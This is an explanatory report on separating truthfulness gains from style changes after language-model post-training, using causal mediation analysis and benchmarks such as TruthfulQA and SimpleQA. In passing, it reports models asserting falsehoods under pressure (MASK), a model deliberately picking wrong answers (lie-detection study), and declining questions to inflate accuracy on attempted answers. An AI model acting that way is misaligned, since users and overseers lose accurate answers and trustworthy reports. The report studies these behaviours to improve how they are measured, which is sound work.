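# Did post-training make a language model more truthful, or only change how it writes?

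## What post-training changes, and what counts as a truthfulness gain

Developers build a chatbot's language model in two stages. They first train a network to predict text, which produces a base model. Everything they do after that is post-training, which turns the base model into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) notes that one aim of post-training is to make the model more truthful. But post-training also changes how the model writes, and the scores that people and programs give its answers depend on the writing as well as the facts.

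Suppose a developer saves copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training and asks two of them what the US poverty rate was in 2020. The earlier checkpoint correctly gives "11.4 percent." The later one gives the same figure in bold under a heading, then adds a bullet explaining that the rate counts people below an official income threshold, another bullet putting this at roughly one American in six, and an offer to break the number down by state. The second bullet is false, since 11.4 percent is about one in nine.

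Many readers would still pick the long answer. Someone who had to ask for the figure probably won't do the division, but will see at a glance that the long answer looks organised and explains its terms. The preference is also partly reasonable, because the long answer does contain more true information. A grader who checks only the headline figure would call it a tie, while one who checks every claim would find that the short answer's single claim is true but one of the long answer's three is false. Whether the later checkpoint scores better, the same or worse therefore depends on who is judging. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (Han, 2026) lists earlier studies that found a bias towards longer answers both in language models acting as judges and in the preference labels that developers train on.

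### What each stage rewards

A base model learns only from how much probability it gave to the token (a word or piece of a word) that came next in the training text. This training does not favor a true sentence over a popular misconception if both are equally likely to appear. Given a question, a base model continues the text, which may produce an answer or more questions.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) still trains the model to predict the next token, but the text is now example prompts with answers to imitate. Training scores the match token by token, so a bullet mark can count as much as a digit. SFT changes a model more when the examples differ more from what it already writes. Han first trained on 2,992 examples and saw almost no change, because the targets nearly matched the model's own output. A second run, on only 519 examples in a much plainer style, cut the share of responses with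 bullets from 97.3% to 0.6%.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people read two answers to a prompt and pick the better one, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their picks. Training then shifts the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. RLHF therefore rewards predicted approval, and it rewards truth only to the extent that the raters noticed it.

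Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same kind of comparison but needs no separate reward model. For a prompt x with a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, training minimises

−log σ( β [ log(π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)) ] )

Here π is the probability that the model in training gives an answer, π₀ is the probability under the model it started from, σ maps a number to the range from 0 to 1, and β sets the scale. DPO rewards the model for raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, so it reinforces whatever differs between the two. In the preference pairs that Han built, the preferred answer is a restyled version of the rejected one, so most of what a model could learn from them is style.

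Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces human approval with an automatic check. A program compares the final answer with a key or runs the model's code against tests. Of the stages described here, only this one has an outside standard of correctness built into its reward. However, the check covers only the final answer, so a false statement earlier in the response does not lower the reward if that answer is right.

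Developers often run several of these methods in sequence, and overviews group them differently. *Dr. Post-Training* (2026) treats SFT, RLHF and RLVR as three paradigms, whereas *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has two and puts learning from preferences under reinforcement learning. The three-way division is more useful for questions of truth because RLHF rewards approval and RLVR rewards matching an answer key, even though they may use the same algorithm.

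### Truthfulness, accuracy, honesty and calibration

Truthfulness is the degree to which a model's assertions are true, regardless of what it represents internally. Test accuracy is narrower, because it is only the share of a test's questions that the model gets right. The two can differ in ordinary use because a test fixes what the model has to assert, while in a free answer the model can add claims that nobody asked for, such as the one-in-six bullet. Declining to answer also loses a mark on most tests without adding a falsehood, so a model that asserts nothing is never untruthful but has a test accuracy of zero.

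A model is honest when it asserts what it takes to be true. *Representation Engineering* (2023) uses this definition to divide failures of truthfulness into capability failures, where the model has the fact wrong, and dishonesty, where it has the fact right but asserts something else. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) measured the two separately. For each test fact, such as the poverty rate, they first gave a model a prompt that offered it a reason to state something false. Then they asked about the fact several times in neutral wording and treated a consistent answer as the model's "belief". Accuracy compares the belief with the truth, and honesty compares the statement made under pressure with the belief. Across 27 models, accuracy tended to rise with the computing power used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty tended to fall (−0.60). With a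 benchmark that mixed the two, researchers could easily mistake growth in knowledge for growth in honesty.

"Belief" here means the answer a model gives consistently when nothing pressures it to answer differently, a working definition that some people will find too generous. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) points out that researchers often cannot tell what, if anything, a model assesses to be true, and that honesty then has no operational definition. Truthfulness avoids this problem because checking it only requires comparing what the model asserts with the facts.

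The literature uses "honesty" and "truthful" inconsistently. *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (2024) collects definitions of honesty that range from not asserting what one disbelieves to an umbrella term covering truthfulness, calibration and self-knowledge. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models defines "truthful" as sincerely asserting only what the model believes. This report calls that honesty, and a model could meet that standard while being wrong about a great deal.

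Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. If it attaches 70 percent confidence to a hundred claims, about seventy should be true. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) lists calibration separately from truthfulness, which makes sense because a model that is right half the time and always expresses 50 percent confidence is perfectly calibrated but not very accurate. Post-training can make calibration worse. Du and colleagues cite 2023 work that found instruction-tuned models overconfident compared with their base models.

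A gain in truthfulness after training could come from better knowledge, or from the model asserting what it already represented as true. *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) gives a fairly clean example of the second. The researchers assembled five settings in which models state things they apparently represent as false. In one, Claude Sonnet 3.7 picks the right option when the question is neutral and a wrong one when the user seems to intend harm. Training on honest replies to unrelated prompts raised the average honesty rate across the settings from 27% to 52%. The training data contained no information about the test questions, so new factual knowledge cannot explain the rise. It is unclear how much of this carries over to everyday questions, because the researchers chose models that lied in these settings or trained them to.

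### Style, and the trouble with hedging

Response style covers the features of an answer that can vary while its factual claims stay fixed. Five of them matter most for judging truthfulness:

- Length, meaning the number of words spent on a given set of claims.
- Markdown, the lightweight markup that produces headings, bullets and bold text.
- Tone, which includes formality, warmth and apology.
- Assertiveness, or how flatly the answer puts a claim.
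- Citations, as far as their look and number go. A citation also claims that a source exists and supports the point, and that part is content.

It is hard to change even the length of a model's answers without changing their content. Han trained a model to write short, plain Korean and found that its answers about securities included the expected risk warnings about 22 percentage points less often. Most of the drop also appeared when Han held the original model to shorter answers. The 22-point figure is provisional because Han could not confirm afterwards which checkpoint had produced which of these responses. Shorter answers can leave out information a reader needs without saying anything false.

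Hedging is harder to classify because it changes both style and content. "The rate was probably 11.4 percent" sounds more modest than "the rate was 11.4 percent", but it also claims less. If the true figure were 11.6, the flat sentence would be false and the hedged one would be hard to fault. A model can therefore avoid falsehoods by adding "probably" everywhere, without knowing any more. If it adds the word mostly where it tends to be wrong, readers can use the word to judge which claims are less reliable. A grader cannot distinguish these two cases from a single answer, and has to check across many answers whether the hedged ones are wrong more often.

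Graders also need a rule for when a hedged response counts as an answer. Ren and colleagues count "some people say" as no clear answer and "all scientific evidence indicates" as a definite one. This rule is reasonable, but it means a change in phrasing alone can change how a response is classified.

Training on style can move this boundary without anyone intending it. Han trained copies of one model, apparently already an assistant, on the same 519 prompts and varied only the text of the target answers. Han then tested each copy on questions about social groups where the context does not settle the answer and the correct response is "unknown". Copies trained on the short restyled targets gave a definite answer 0.82 percentage points more often than the original model on average, while copies trained on the unedited targets did so 1.53 points less often. These shifts are small and come from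 three runs each, though the results of the two sets did not overlap. Han could not establish whether shortness or missing hedges caused the difference, because results varied too much across the runs designed to keep answers short and preserve the hedges.

### Post-training does not push style in one direction

Post-training does not always make answers longer and more heavily formatted, so one standard correction is not enough. *The Last Fingerprint* (Freeburg, 2026) describes the usual expectation that RLHF produces more structured text because raters like it. Freeburg asserts this preference without measuring it, and the paper's own comparison of a base model with its tuned version found the opposite effect. On ten essay topics, the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B produced 28 markdown features in 8,186 words, while the instruction-tuned version produced 5 in 9,241.

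One independent researcher ran this small test on compressed copies of the models, using essay requests, which give an assistant little reason to use bullets. In a separate run, the tuned model used 1.91 markdown features per thousand words, several times its rate in the direct comparison (about 0.5) but still below the base model's 3.4. The tuned model may use less markdown than the base model on this kind of prompt, but these results don't justify the same conclusion about other models.

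Mahapatra (2026), in *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, compared four base models with their tuned versions on 24 features of style, measuring how heavily each model used a feature relative to human-written text. Average over-use fell by 14% for Llama 3.1 8B, but rose by 174% for Llama 3.2 3B, 138% for Mistral 7B and 1,194% for OLMo 1B. None of the four changes was statistically significant, and Mahapatra concludes that tuning does not worsen this over-use. That conclusion seems too strong, because a few extreme features dominate the averages (headings alone make up more than four fifths of the tuned OLMo's score), and a test on such averages would detect only enormous effects. These results do not justify assuming that tuning either raises or lowers over-use, so anyone comparing two checkpoints has to measure the style of both.

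### Four outcomes to tell apart

Suppose a model answers 100 factual questions before post-training, 60 correctly and 40 wrongly, all in the same confident tone. After post-training, its ratings go up. The invented figures below show four different things that could have happened.

| Outcome | Right | Wrong | Declined | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More true answers | 70 | 30 | 0 | Ten errors became correct answers |
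| Fewer attempts | 50 | 10 | 40 | The model declines most questions it would get wrong, and some it would get right |
| Better-signalled uncertainty | 60 | 40 | 0 | The model marks 35 of the wrong answers and 5 of the right ones as doubtful |
| The same claims, better presented | 60 | 40 | 0 | Headings, a warmer tone, clearer sentences |

When the model attempts fewer questions, the share of its answers that are correct (precision) rises from 60% to 83%, but users receive ten fewer correct answers. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm wrong answers do. Signalling uncertainty better doesn't change the underlying answers, but it helps readers decide which ones to check. Better presentation may make an answer easier to use, but it doesn't make any claim more accurate, and it can make the 40 wrong answers more credible. A single training run can produce several of these changes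 at once, and the model can give fewer correct answers even as its ratings rise.

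## The causal question: which effect is being estimated

Suppose a judge's average score for a model rises by 12 points after post-training, and the developer wants to know how much of the rise came from better content and how much from style. That depends on what score the judge would have given if training had changed the claims but not the writing. The answers from before and after training can't settle this alone, because neither set shows that combination. Medical statisticians have worked on questions of this form since the 1980s. It follows from their work that "the part due to style" can refer to several quantities, whose values can differ in the same data.

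### Style as a mediator and as a confounder

A potential outcome is the result that would follow if someone set a cause to a particular value. Here, Y(1) is the score the judge would give the new checkpoint's answer to a prompt, and Y(0) is the score it would give the old checkpoint's answer. The effect of training on that prompt's score is Y(1) − Y(0). In medicine, a researcher sees only one of the two outcomes, because a patient either takes the drug or doesn't. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025) faced the same problem in *RATE*, which studies how reward models respond to single attributes of a text, because a dataset usually contains either the positive or the negative version of a review, not both. But someone who has saved both checkpoints can observe both outcomes by running each checkpoint on the same prompt.

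A causal diagram has an arrow from each cause to whatever it directly affects. Here training has arrows to content, meaning the claims an answer makes, and to style. Content and style each have an arrow to the judge's score. Content also has an arrow to style, because a model with more to report tends to write more and use more bullets. The difficulty of the prompt affects content, style and score. The second outcome is verified correctness, which is whether the claims match an answer key. Content has an arrow to verified correctness but style does not, because putting a figure in bold doesn't change whether it is correct.

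In this diagram, style mediates training's effect on the score, because training changes the style and the style changes the score. A developer who only wants to know whether users will like the new checkpoint has no reason to remove the part of the effect that comes through style.

Style has a different role when someone uses the scores to infer truthfulness. The supposed cause is now the truth of the claims, and scores may differ for some other reason. If training made the answers both more correct and better formatted, correctness and scores would rise together even if the judge never checked a fact, so style would be a confounder. (Strictly, training is the common cause and affects the score through style, but adjusting for style would still block that path.) Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, treat length and formatting as confounders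 when they analyse votes from a public site where people compare two models' answers. They concede that the definition of a confounder is "to some extent up to our interpretation". Because it is, an analyst has to state the question before choosing what to adjust for.

### Total, controlled and natural effects

Y(t, s) is the score of an answer from checkpoint t (0 for old, 1 for new) after someone rewrites it in style s. S(t) is the style checkpoint t uses by default, and E is the average over prompts.

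- The total effect is E[Y(1) − Y(0)]. It includes everything training did to the score.
- The controlled direct effect is E[Y(1, s) − Y(0, s)]. Both checkpoints' answers appear in one set style, such as plain prose, and there is a separate value for each style.
- The natural direct effect is E[Y(1, S(0)) − Y(0, S(0))]. Each new answer appears in the style the old checkpoint used for the same prompt.
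- The natural indirect effect is E[Y(0, S(1)) − Y(0, S(0))]. The old content stays and only the style moves, to whatever the new checkpoint used for that prompt.

*Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015), a review of the statistician's work, traces controlled direct effects to a 1986 paper. It notes that every version of a direct effect is defined by what would happen if the mediator "remained unchanged", but that the versions differ in what this means. Robins and Greenland (1992) defined the natural effects in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, as did Pearl (2013) in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, first published in 2001.

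Pearl's example shows that the two direct effects can differ greatly. A patient takes aspirin only when on a certain drug, and the drug works only together with aspirin. The natural direct effect is zero, because it holds aspirin at the amount the patient would take without the drug, which is none, and the drug then does nothing. If a doctor gives aspirin either way, the drug works, and the controlled direct effect is positive. The same could happen with a model that learns to compare ten products accurately. If readers can follow the comparison only in a table and the old checkpoint never used tables, the judge's scores may show no improvement in the old style and a large one in tables.

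A developer whose app strips out all formatting needs the controlled direct effect for plain text. The natural direct effect is the right quantity for finding out whether the gain would have survived if training had not changed the model's style. Only the natural direct effect has an indirect counterpart, because, as Pearl explains, no set of variables can be held fixed to block the direct path while leaving the indirect path open. Anyone who reports "the share due to style" is therefore relying on a natural effect.

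### What each effect requires

VanderWeele (2016), in *Mediation Analysis*, lists four assumptions. Applied to training, style and score, they are:

1. No uncontrolled factor affects both which checkpoint answers and the score.
2. No uncontrolled factor affects both the style and the score.
3. No uncontrolled factor affects both which checkpoint answers and the style.
4. No common cause of style and score is itself a result of training.

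The total effect needs only the first. Controlled direct effects need the first and second, and natural effects need all four.

When a researcher runs two matched checkpoints on the same prompts, the first and third assumptions hold by design, because the researcher decides which checkpoint answers. The second may still fail, because the researcher doesn't assign the style of an answer. The model produces it along with the content, in response to the prompt. The fourth assumption fails in the diagram above, since training changes content, and content affects both style and score. VanderWeele writes that in this situation researchers generally can't separate the direct and indirect effects without strong modelling assumptions, even with data on every variable. They can still estimate controlled direct effects, but they need more specialised methods than ordinary regression.

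The alternative is to set the style by experiment. Robins and Greenland proved that randomising the exposure alone does not separate direct from indirect effects. If the exposure and the mediator interact, randomising both isn't enough either. In Pearl's example, a natural effect depends on how much aspirin each untreated patient would have taken if treated, so measuring it would require both treating and not treating the same patient, which is impossible.

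Language models remove much of this obstacle because prompts can be reused. A researcher can see which style each checkpoint uses for every prompt, rewrite the new answer in the old style, and have the judge score the result. Models can answer differently from one run to the next, so the researcher should draw several answers per prompt and average the scores. The main remaining requirement is that the rewriting changes only style. *Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments* (2012) adds that a natural direct effect has empirical meaning only if it is clear how someone could carry out the intervention. Documenting the rewriting procedure so that others can repeat it largely meets that condition.

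### A crossed design

The simplest such experiment crosses two sources of content with two styles. The researcher keeps each checkpoint's answers as they are and also rewrites them in the other checkpoint's style, and one judge scores all four sets. These scores are invented:

| Answers written by | In the old style | In the new style |
|---|---|---|
| Old checkpoint | 50 | 57 |
| New checkpoint | 53 | 62 |

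The total gain is 12 points, from 50 to 62. If the content is changed first, the score rises to 53 and the new style then adds 9, so content contributes 3 points. If the style is changed first, the score rises to 57 and the new content then adds 5. The data give no reason to prefer either order, so one developer could report that content accounted for a quarter of the gain and another that it accounted for over two fifths, using the same four scores.

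| Quantity | Comparison | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Total effect | 62 − 50 | 12 |
| Content, in the old style (natural direct effect) | 53 − 50 | 3 |
| Content, in the new style | 62 − 57 | 5 |
| Style, on the old content (natural indirect effect) | 57 − 50 | 7 |
| Style, on the new content | 62 − 53 | 9 |
| Interaction | (62 − 57) − (53 − 50) | 2 |

If each checkpoint writes all its answers in one uniform style, the two content figures are also the controlled direct effects for those styles.

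The natural direct and indirect effects add up to 10, which is 2 short of the total. The missing 2 points are an interaction, because the new style adds more to the new content than to the old. Perhaps the new checkpoint gives step-by-step explanations that are easier to follow as a numbered list, or perhaps the judge rewards good formatting more when an answer is detailed. We can't tell which from the scores. Pearl proves that the total equals the natural direct effect minus the indirect effect of the reverse change. Here, moving the new answers back into the old style changes their score by −9, so the total is 3 − (−9) = 12. *A Three-way Decomposition of a Total Effect* (VanderWeele, 2013) reports the interaction separately, which here gives 3 + 7 + 2.

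Reporting all four scores separately is better because the interaction between style and content can be the whole effect. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats an example of a drug that activates proteins in the body and then attacks a disease jointly with them. Neither the drug nor the activated proteins work alone, so the direct and indirect effects are both zero while the total effect is not. An analyst who reported only a style share and a content share would have to assign such an effect to one of them arbitrarily.

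The researcher should also check every answer against an answer key before and after rewriting. A faithful rewrite leaves correctness unchanged, so if 60% of the old checkpoint's answers are correct in the old style, 60% should be correct in the new one. If 66% of the new checkpoint's answers are correct as written but only 61% are correct after rewriting, the rewriting has altered claims, and the score of 53 no longer measures the new content. The comparison must be made answer by answer, because a rewriter could make five correct answers wrong and five wrong answers correct without changing the percentage. Even then, the check misses changes to any claim that the key doesn't cover.

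Measuring correctness also shows whether the content became more truthful, which the four scores can't establish. The content share of 3 or 5 points reflects how much the judge values the content, and that may depend on completeness, relevance or agreement with the user as well as truth. The new checkpoint could get the same scores if its correctness rose from 60% to 66%, stayed at 60%, or fell to 55%. If it fell, training would have made the content less true while raising the judge's rating of it.

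The basic design has another flaw. The 50 and the 62 come from untouched answers, while the 53 and the 57 come from rewritten ones. Reber and colleagues saw a model correct typos when asked only to change something else, and a judge may reward those corrections. Their double-rewrite estimator addresses this by rewriting the comparison text too.

### Why adjusting for observed style can mislead

Rewriting answers takes effort, and existing votes compare only the original answers. Many analysts therefore record the length and formatting of each answer and add them to a regression, which estimates the difference between models among answers of similar style. This adjustment isn't equivalent to setting the style by rewriting, and the estimate can be wrong even with unlimited data.

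The adjustment removes any quality that works through style, such as ease of reading. *Judging the Judges* (2026) included a small test of how much people value ease of reading, comparing markdown and plain versions of 30 answers. Two human annotators preferred markdown in 57% of their 60 verdicts. Four of the five model judges preferred it 17 to 40 percentage points more often, and the fifth was close to the human rate. *Judging the Judges* labels the excess over the human rate as bias and allows that the rest may reflect readability. That seems sensible for the model judges, but 60 verdicts are too few to distinguish 57% from an even split, so the size of the human preference remains unknown.

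Li and colleagues acknowledge a related problem in their adjustment. On reasoning questions, answers that work through the steps are longer and more likely to be right. A regression that controls for length but not reasoning will attribute some of the benefit of reasoning to length, so the adjusted score of a model that reasons well will be too low.

Adjusting for length can also make training appear to have an effect when it has none. Suppose half the prompts are easy and half are hard, and the judge gives every answer to an easy prompt 60 and every answer to a hard prompt 40, regardless of which checkpoint wrote it or how it is written. The old checkpoint writes long answers only to hard prompts, and the new one writes long answers to everything. Both average 50, so training has no effect on the score. Among long answers, however, the old checkpoint averages 40 because they are all answers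 to hard prompts, while the new one averages 50 because they cover both kinds. An analyst who adjusts for length but hasn't recorded difficulty will wrongly report that training added 10 points and that writing long answers lowers the score by 20.

Epidemiologists call this collider bias. A collider is a variable that two others both influence, as training and difficulty both influence length here. Comparing answers of equal length therefore makes training and difficulty appear related when they aren't. *Collider stratification bias II* (Banack, Mayeda and colleagues, 2024) stresses that the resulting estimates describe no causal relationship in any population, including the one that supplied the data.

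Even when the treatment is randomised, adjusting for something it affects can bias the estimate of its direct effect. VanderWeele discusses a trial that randomly assigned patients to cognitive behavioural therapy. After three months, the treated patients had fewer depressive symptoms but were also taking more antidepressants, which raised the question of whether the drugs explained the benefit. A regression on both therapy and antidepressant use made the antidepressants look harmful and the direct effect of therapy look larger than its total effect. VanderWeele explains that the people taking antidepressants were probably those in the most difficult circumstances, which the regression did not account for.

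Comparing the checkpoints prompt by prompt would fix the invented example above, because both answers then face the same difficulty. It wouldn't help with causes that vary between two answers to one prompt, such as whether the model happened to recall the relevant fact. VanderWeele describes a way to bound the damage for yes-or-no outcomes. Suppose the missing factor can multiply the chance of a favourable verdict by at most γ, and is at most λ times as common under the new checkpoint as under the old among answers of the same style. The estimated direct effect, expressed as a ratio, is then too high by a factor of at most

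B = γλ / (γ + λ − 1)

With γ and λ both equal to 2, B is 1.33, so an apparent 30% increase in favourable verdicts (a ratio of 1.3) could be no increase. The formula assumes that training doesn't affect the missing factor, which is reasonable for prompt difficulty but not for what the model recalls.

Regression also needs overlap in style. If every new answer has headings and no old one does, there are no comparable pairs, and the adjusted difference depends entirely on the formula the analyst chose. Measuring style in more detail can make this worse. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026) points out that a detailed enough numerical summary of a text will predict the treatment perfectly, because the treatment is part of the text. The same could happen with checkpoints if the summary captures enough of their habits to identify which one wrote each answer.

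Even the change in a coefficient after adjustment is hard to interpret. Logistic regression, the usual tool for analyzing wins and losses, models odds, and its coefficients tend to grow when the analyst adds any variable that predicts the outcome. Suppose half of each checkpoint's answers have bullets, so that bullets can't explain any difference between the two. With bullets, the old checkpoint passes 80% of the time and the new one 94%. Without them, the figures are 20% and 50%. Training multiplies the odds of passing by about 4 in both groups. When the groups are combined, the pass rates are 50% and 72%, and the odds rise by a factor of only 2.6. Greenland, Robins and Pearl (1999), in *Confounding and Collapsibility in Causal Inference*, distinguish this effect, called noncollapsibility, from confounding. VanderWeele notes that an analyst who subtracts the adjusted coefficient from the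 unadjusted one and calls the difference the share due to style will generally underestimate that share, even when the four assumptions hold.

### Style instructions and quasi-experiments

An easier experiment than rewriting answers is to add "answer in plain prose, without headings" to a random half of the prompts. Randomisation makes the average difference in score a sound estimate of the effect of adding that sentence, which is all a developer considering such an instruction needs. But the model writes a new answer each time, so the answer's content may change as well as its style. *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (2018) describes the general problem that analysts can usually randomise only whole texts, while the effects they care about belong to features within them. *The Confounder Trap* (2026) likewise separates the effect of changing one attribute that a reader perceives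 from the effect of assigning a label, which may change other attributes too. If one of the checkpoints is a base model, it may not follow the instruction, and the two checkpoints' answers would then still differ in style.

When researchers can't set a cause directly, they can use an instrument, which is a variable that changes the supposed cause, affects the outcome only through that cause, and shares no hidden causes with the outcome. Here, the random instruction could be the instrument and answer length the cause. If the instruction shortens answers by 100 words on average and lowers the score by 4 points, the estimated effect is 4 points per 100 words. Randomisation rules out hidden common causes, and a word count shows whether the instruction changed the length. However, the instruction usually fails the remaining requirement because it also affects the score in ways other than through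 length.

Han's Korean model, for instance, dropped risk warnings when Han held it to shorter answers. Suppose that in the example above 1 of the 4 lost points came from a missing warning. The true effect of length is then 3 points per 100 words, and the estimate of 4 is a third too high. A weaker instruction increases the error. If it shortens answers by only 10 words but the warning still disappears, the score falls by 1.3 points, which gives an estimate of 13 points per 100 words. An instruction also tends to change length, bullets and tone together, and one instrument can't separate their effects. Reber and colleagues make a similar criticism of work that asked a model to respond "in a kind way", since the kind and ordinary answers may differ in other ways too.

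Another approach, difference-in-differences, uses a comparison group that the treatment of interest didn't reach, and assumes that the change in that group would have happened anyway. The comparison group could be questions so easy that both checkpoints always answer them correctly. If scores on these rise by 7 points, the rise presumably comes from style. If scores on harder questions rise by 12, the analyst credits the remaining 5 points to content.

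This subtraction works only if the change in style would also have added 7 points on the harder questions. In the crossed design, it added 7 points on one set of content and 9 on the other, which is enough of a difference to make the subtraction unreliable. The assumption is also doubtful when judges do the scoring, because they can recognize a correct answer to an easy question but may have little except presentation to go on when a question is hard.

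A better comparison group would be a second copy of the model, trained on restyled answers that contain no new facts. The analyst would subtract that copy's gain from the gain of the fully trained model. This comparison requires the two copies to end up with similar styles, which the analyst can measure, and the style-only training to not change content. Han's results cast doubt on the second condition, because training on restyled targets slightly changed how often the model committed to a definite answer.

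Of these designs, the crossed one with checked rewrites has the clearest advantage. It mainly assumes that the rewrites preserve the claims, which people can test by reading them. By contrast, nobody can directly observe whether an instruction affected the score only through length, or what style alone would have added on hard questions.

### Can anyone separate style from content?

A sceptic can reply that no rewrite preserves the claims, because style and content aren't separate. Adding or removing a hedge changes a claim, a numbered list can imply a ranking, and deleting the heading "Risks" may delete the only statement that the items below it are risks. On this view, the 53 in the crossed design is the score of a third answer, not of the new content in the old style.

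Research on the effects of language faces the same problem. *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (2024) gives the example of factual inaccuracies that occur alongside inflammatory wording. A simple comparison mixes the effects of the two, so the paper defines an isolated effect, which is the effect of one attribute averaged over all possible variations of the rest of the text. *Text-Transport* (2023) instead estimates the effect of an attribute together with the attributes that usually accompany it. Its reason is that optimism, for example, nearly always comes with positive emotion, and it is hard to say what the effect of optimism without positive emotion would mean.

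The sceptic is right about "style" as a whole, but an analyst can limit the estimate to named attributes, for instance by measuring the effect of removing bold type, bullets and uninformative headings while keeping every sentence. For attributes visible in the words or the markup, *The Confounder Trap* considers it natural to assume that readers perceive what the analyst has labelled. The assumption is much weaker for warmth or formality. Reber and colleagues accept that some ambiguity is unavoidable, and note that the wording of a rewrite instruction helps to fix which attribute is under study. For example, "more helpful" and "more helpful, with additional relevant information" are different treatments.

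The analyst can then check whether the rewrites changed any claims. Two readers list the claims in each version without knowing which is the original, and record any claim that appears in only one version or is stronger in one than in the other. Publishing the share of rewrites that fail this check lets others judge how far to trust the result. The analyst should report the scores both with and without the failed rewrites, because dropping them leaves only the answers whose style was easiest to change.

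This reply works well for formatting, and fairly well for length as long as the shorter version loses only repetition. It doesn't work for hedging, which is part of the content. It also leaves every stylistic feature the analyst didn't name in the content share, along with the judge's reaction to that feature. Verified correctness is much less exposed to this problem. Reclassifying warmth between style and content could change the 3 points and the 9, but it wouldn't change how many answers match the key.

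## Measures of truth that do not depend on a judge's taste

To check whether an answer is true, a researcher needs an answer key or some other outside source. Measures of truth differ in how much interpretation it takes to compare the answer with that source. Scoring a multiple-choice test takes almost none, while fact-checking a ten-paragraph answer takes a lot, and another language model usually does it. With each added step of interpretation, the answer's style affects the score more.

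### Multiple choice

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), the best-known test of this kind, has 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. The best model tested was truthful on 58% of them, compared with 94% for humans. The largest models, which imitate human text most closely, were generally the least truthful.

In the version called MC1, a program computes the probability the model gives each option as a continuation of the question. The model gets the mark if the one true option has the highest probability. MC2 allows several true options, and the score is their share of the total probability. If two true options have probabilities of 0.02 and 0.01 and the only false one has 0.03, the score is 0.5. In the procedure *LoFiT* (2024) describes, the model writes nothing, so bullets and apologies can't affect the result.

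The phrasing of the options can affect a multiple-choice score. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) reproduces a question about whether tap water is safe to drink, for which the right option is "It depends on your current location." A checkpoint that has learned to prefer qualified sentences will tend to get this right even if it has learned nothing about water. Length also matters because each extra word lowers the probability of a whole sentence, so training that favours short sentences will help short options, whether they are true or false.

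Researchers also administer the same questions in different ways. *LoFiT* scores each option separately, *Scaling Language Models* (2021) puts all the options in the prompt, and *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* requires an exact match with the right choice. A strict match on the letter may reject "The answer is B" even when B is correct. A base model may not give a letter, so some of its apparent gain after post-training could come from learning the answer format. TruthfulQA also has a free-answer mode, but its scores come from models trained as judges or from similarity to reference sentences, and both depend on wording.

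In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) consider TruthfulQA saturated, meaning that leading models score too high for it to separate them. *No One Size Fits All* (2026) still uses it, with MC1 as the main TruthfulQA score. TruthfulQA may still be informative for small models, though its questions have been public since 2021 and may be in a model's training data.

### Matching strings

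In string matching, the model writes its own answer, and a program searches the response for any answer listed in the key, such as "United Kingdom", "UK" or "Britain". The survey *Factuality of Large Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes exact match as the usual rule for short answers. Under that rule, the whole response must be identical to one of the listed answers, so a full sentence fails even when it is correct.

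A looser rule accepts an alias anywhere in the response, which favours long answers. If the question is which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup, and the answer is Wout Weghorst, then "Virgil van Dijk and Wout Weghorst" and "It wasn't Wout Weghorst" both pass. If a model can narrow a question down to three equally likely names, it will be marked correct a third of the time by giving one name and every time by giving all three.

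Post-training that makes answers longer can therefore raise a checkpoint's score under the loose rule and lower it under the strict one. Applying both rules takes almost no extra work, and if the better checkpoint depends on the rule, the format is probably responsible. A researcher who instead asks for the answer on a marked final line should report how often each checkpoint failed to produce that line. A further problem is that *HalluLens* (2025) counts the older question sets TriviaQA and Natural Questions as saturated.

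### Correct, incorrect or not attempted

Unlike either of those methods, SimpleQA can distinguish a refusal from an error, because a grader reads each response. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) built it from 4,326 short questions with one answer each and described it in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*. One person wrote a question and its answer, a second person answered it independently, and the researchers kept the question only if the two answers agreed.

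A prompted ChatGPT model then compares each response with the reference answer. It marks a response correct if it contains the full reference answer and contradicts none of it, and incorrect if it contradicts the reference, even with a hedge. It marks a response "not attempted" if it neither contains the full answer nor contradicts it. "Virgil van Dijk and Wout Weghorst", which string matching would accept, is therefore incorrect.

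Declining to answer can produce a large apparent gain under this scheme. Suppose a developer asks two checkpoints the same 100 questions:

| | Old checkpoint | New checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 40 | 38 |
| Wrong | 60 | 22 |
| Not attempted | 0 | 40 |
| Accuracy on all questions | 40% | 38% |
| Accuracy on attempts | 40% | 63% |
| F-score | 40% | 47.5% |

The F-score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on all questions and accuracy on attempted questions. With c correct answers, i incorrect answers and n unattempted questions, it equals 2c / (2c + 2i + n). Users get two fewer right answers and 38 fewer wrong ones, which the developer could truthfully report as a gain of 23 points in accuracy on attempted questions, a gain of 7.5 points in F-score, or a loss of 2 points in accuracy on all questions.

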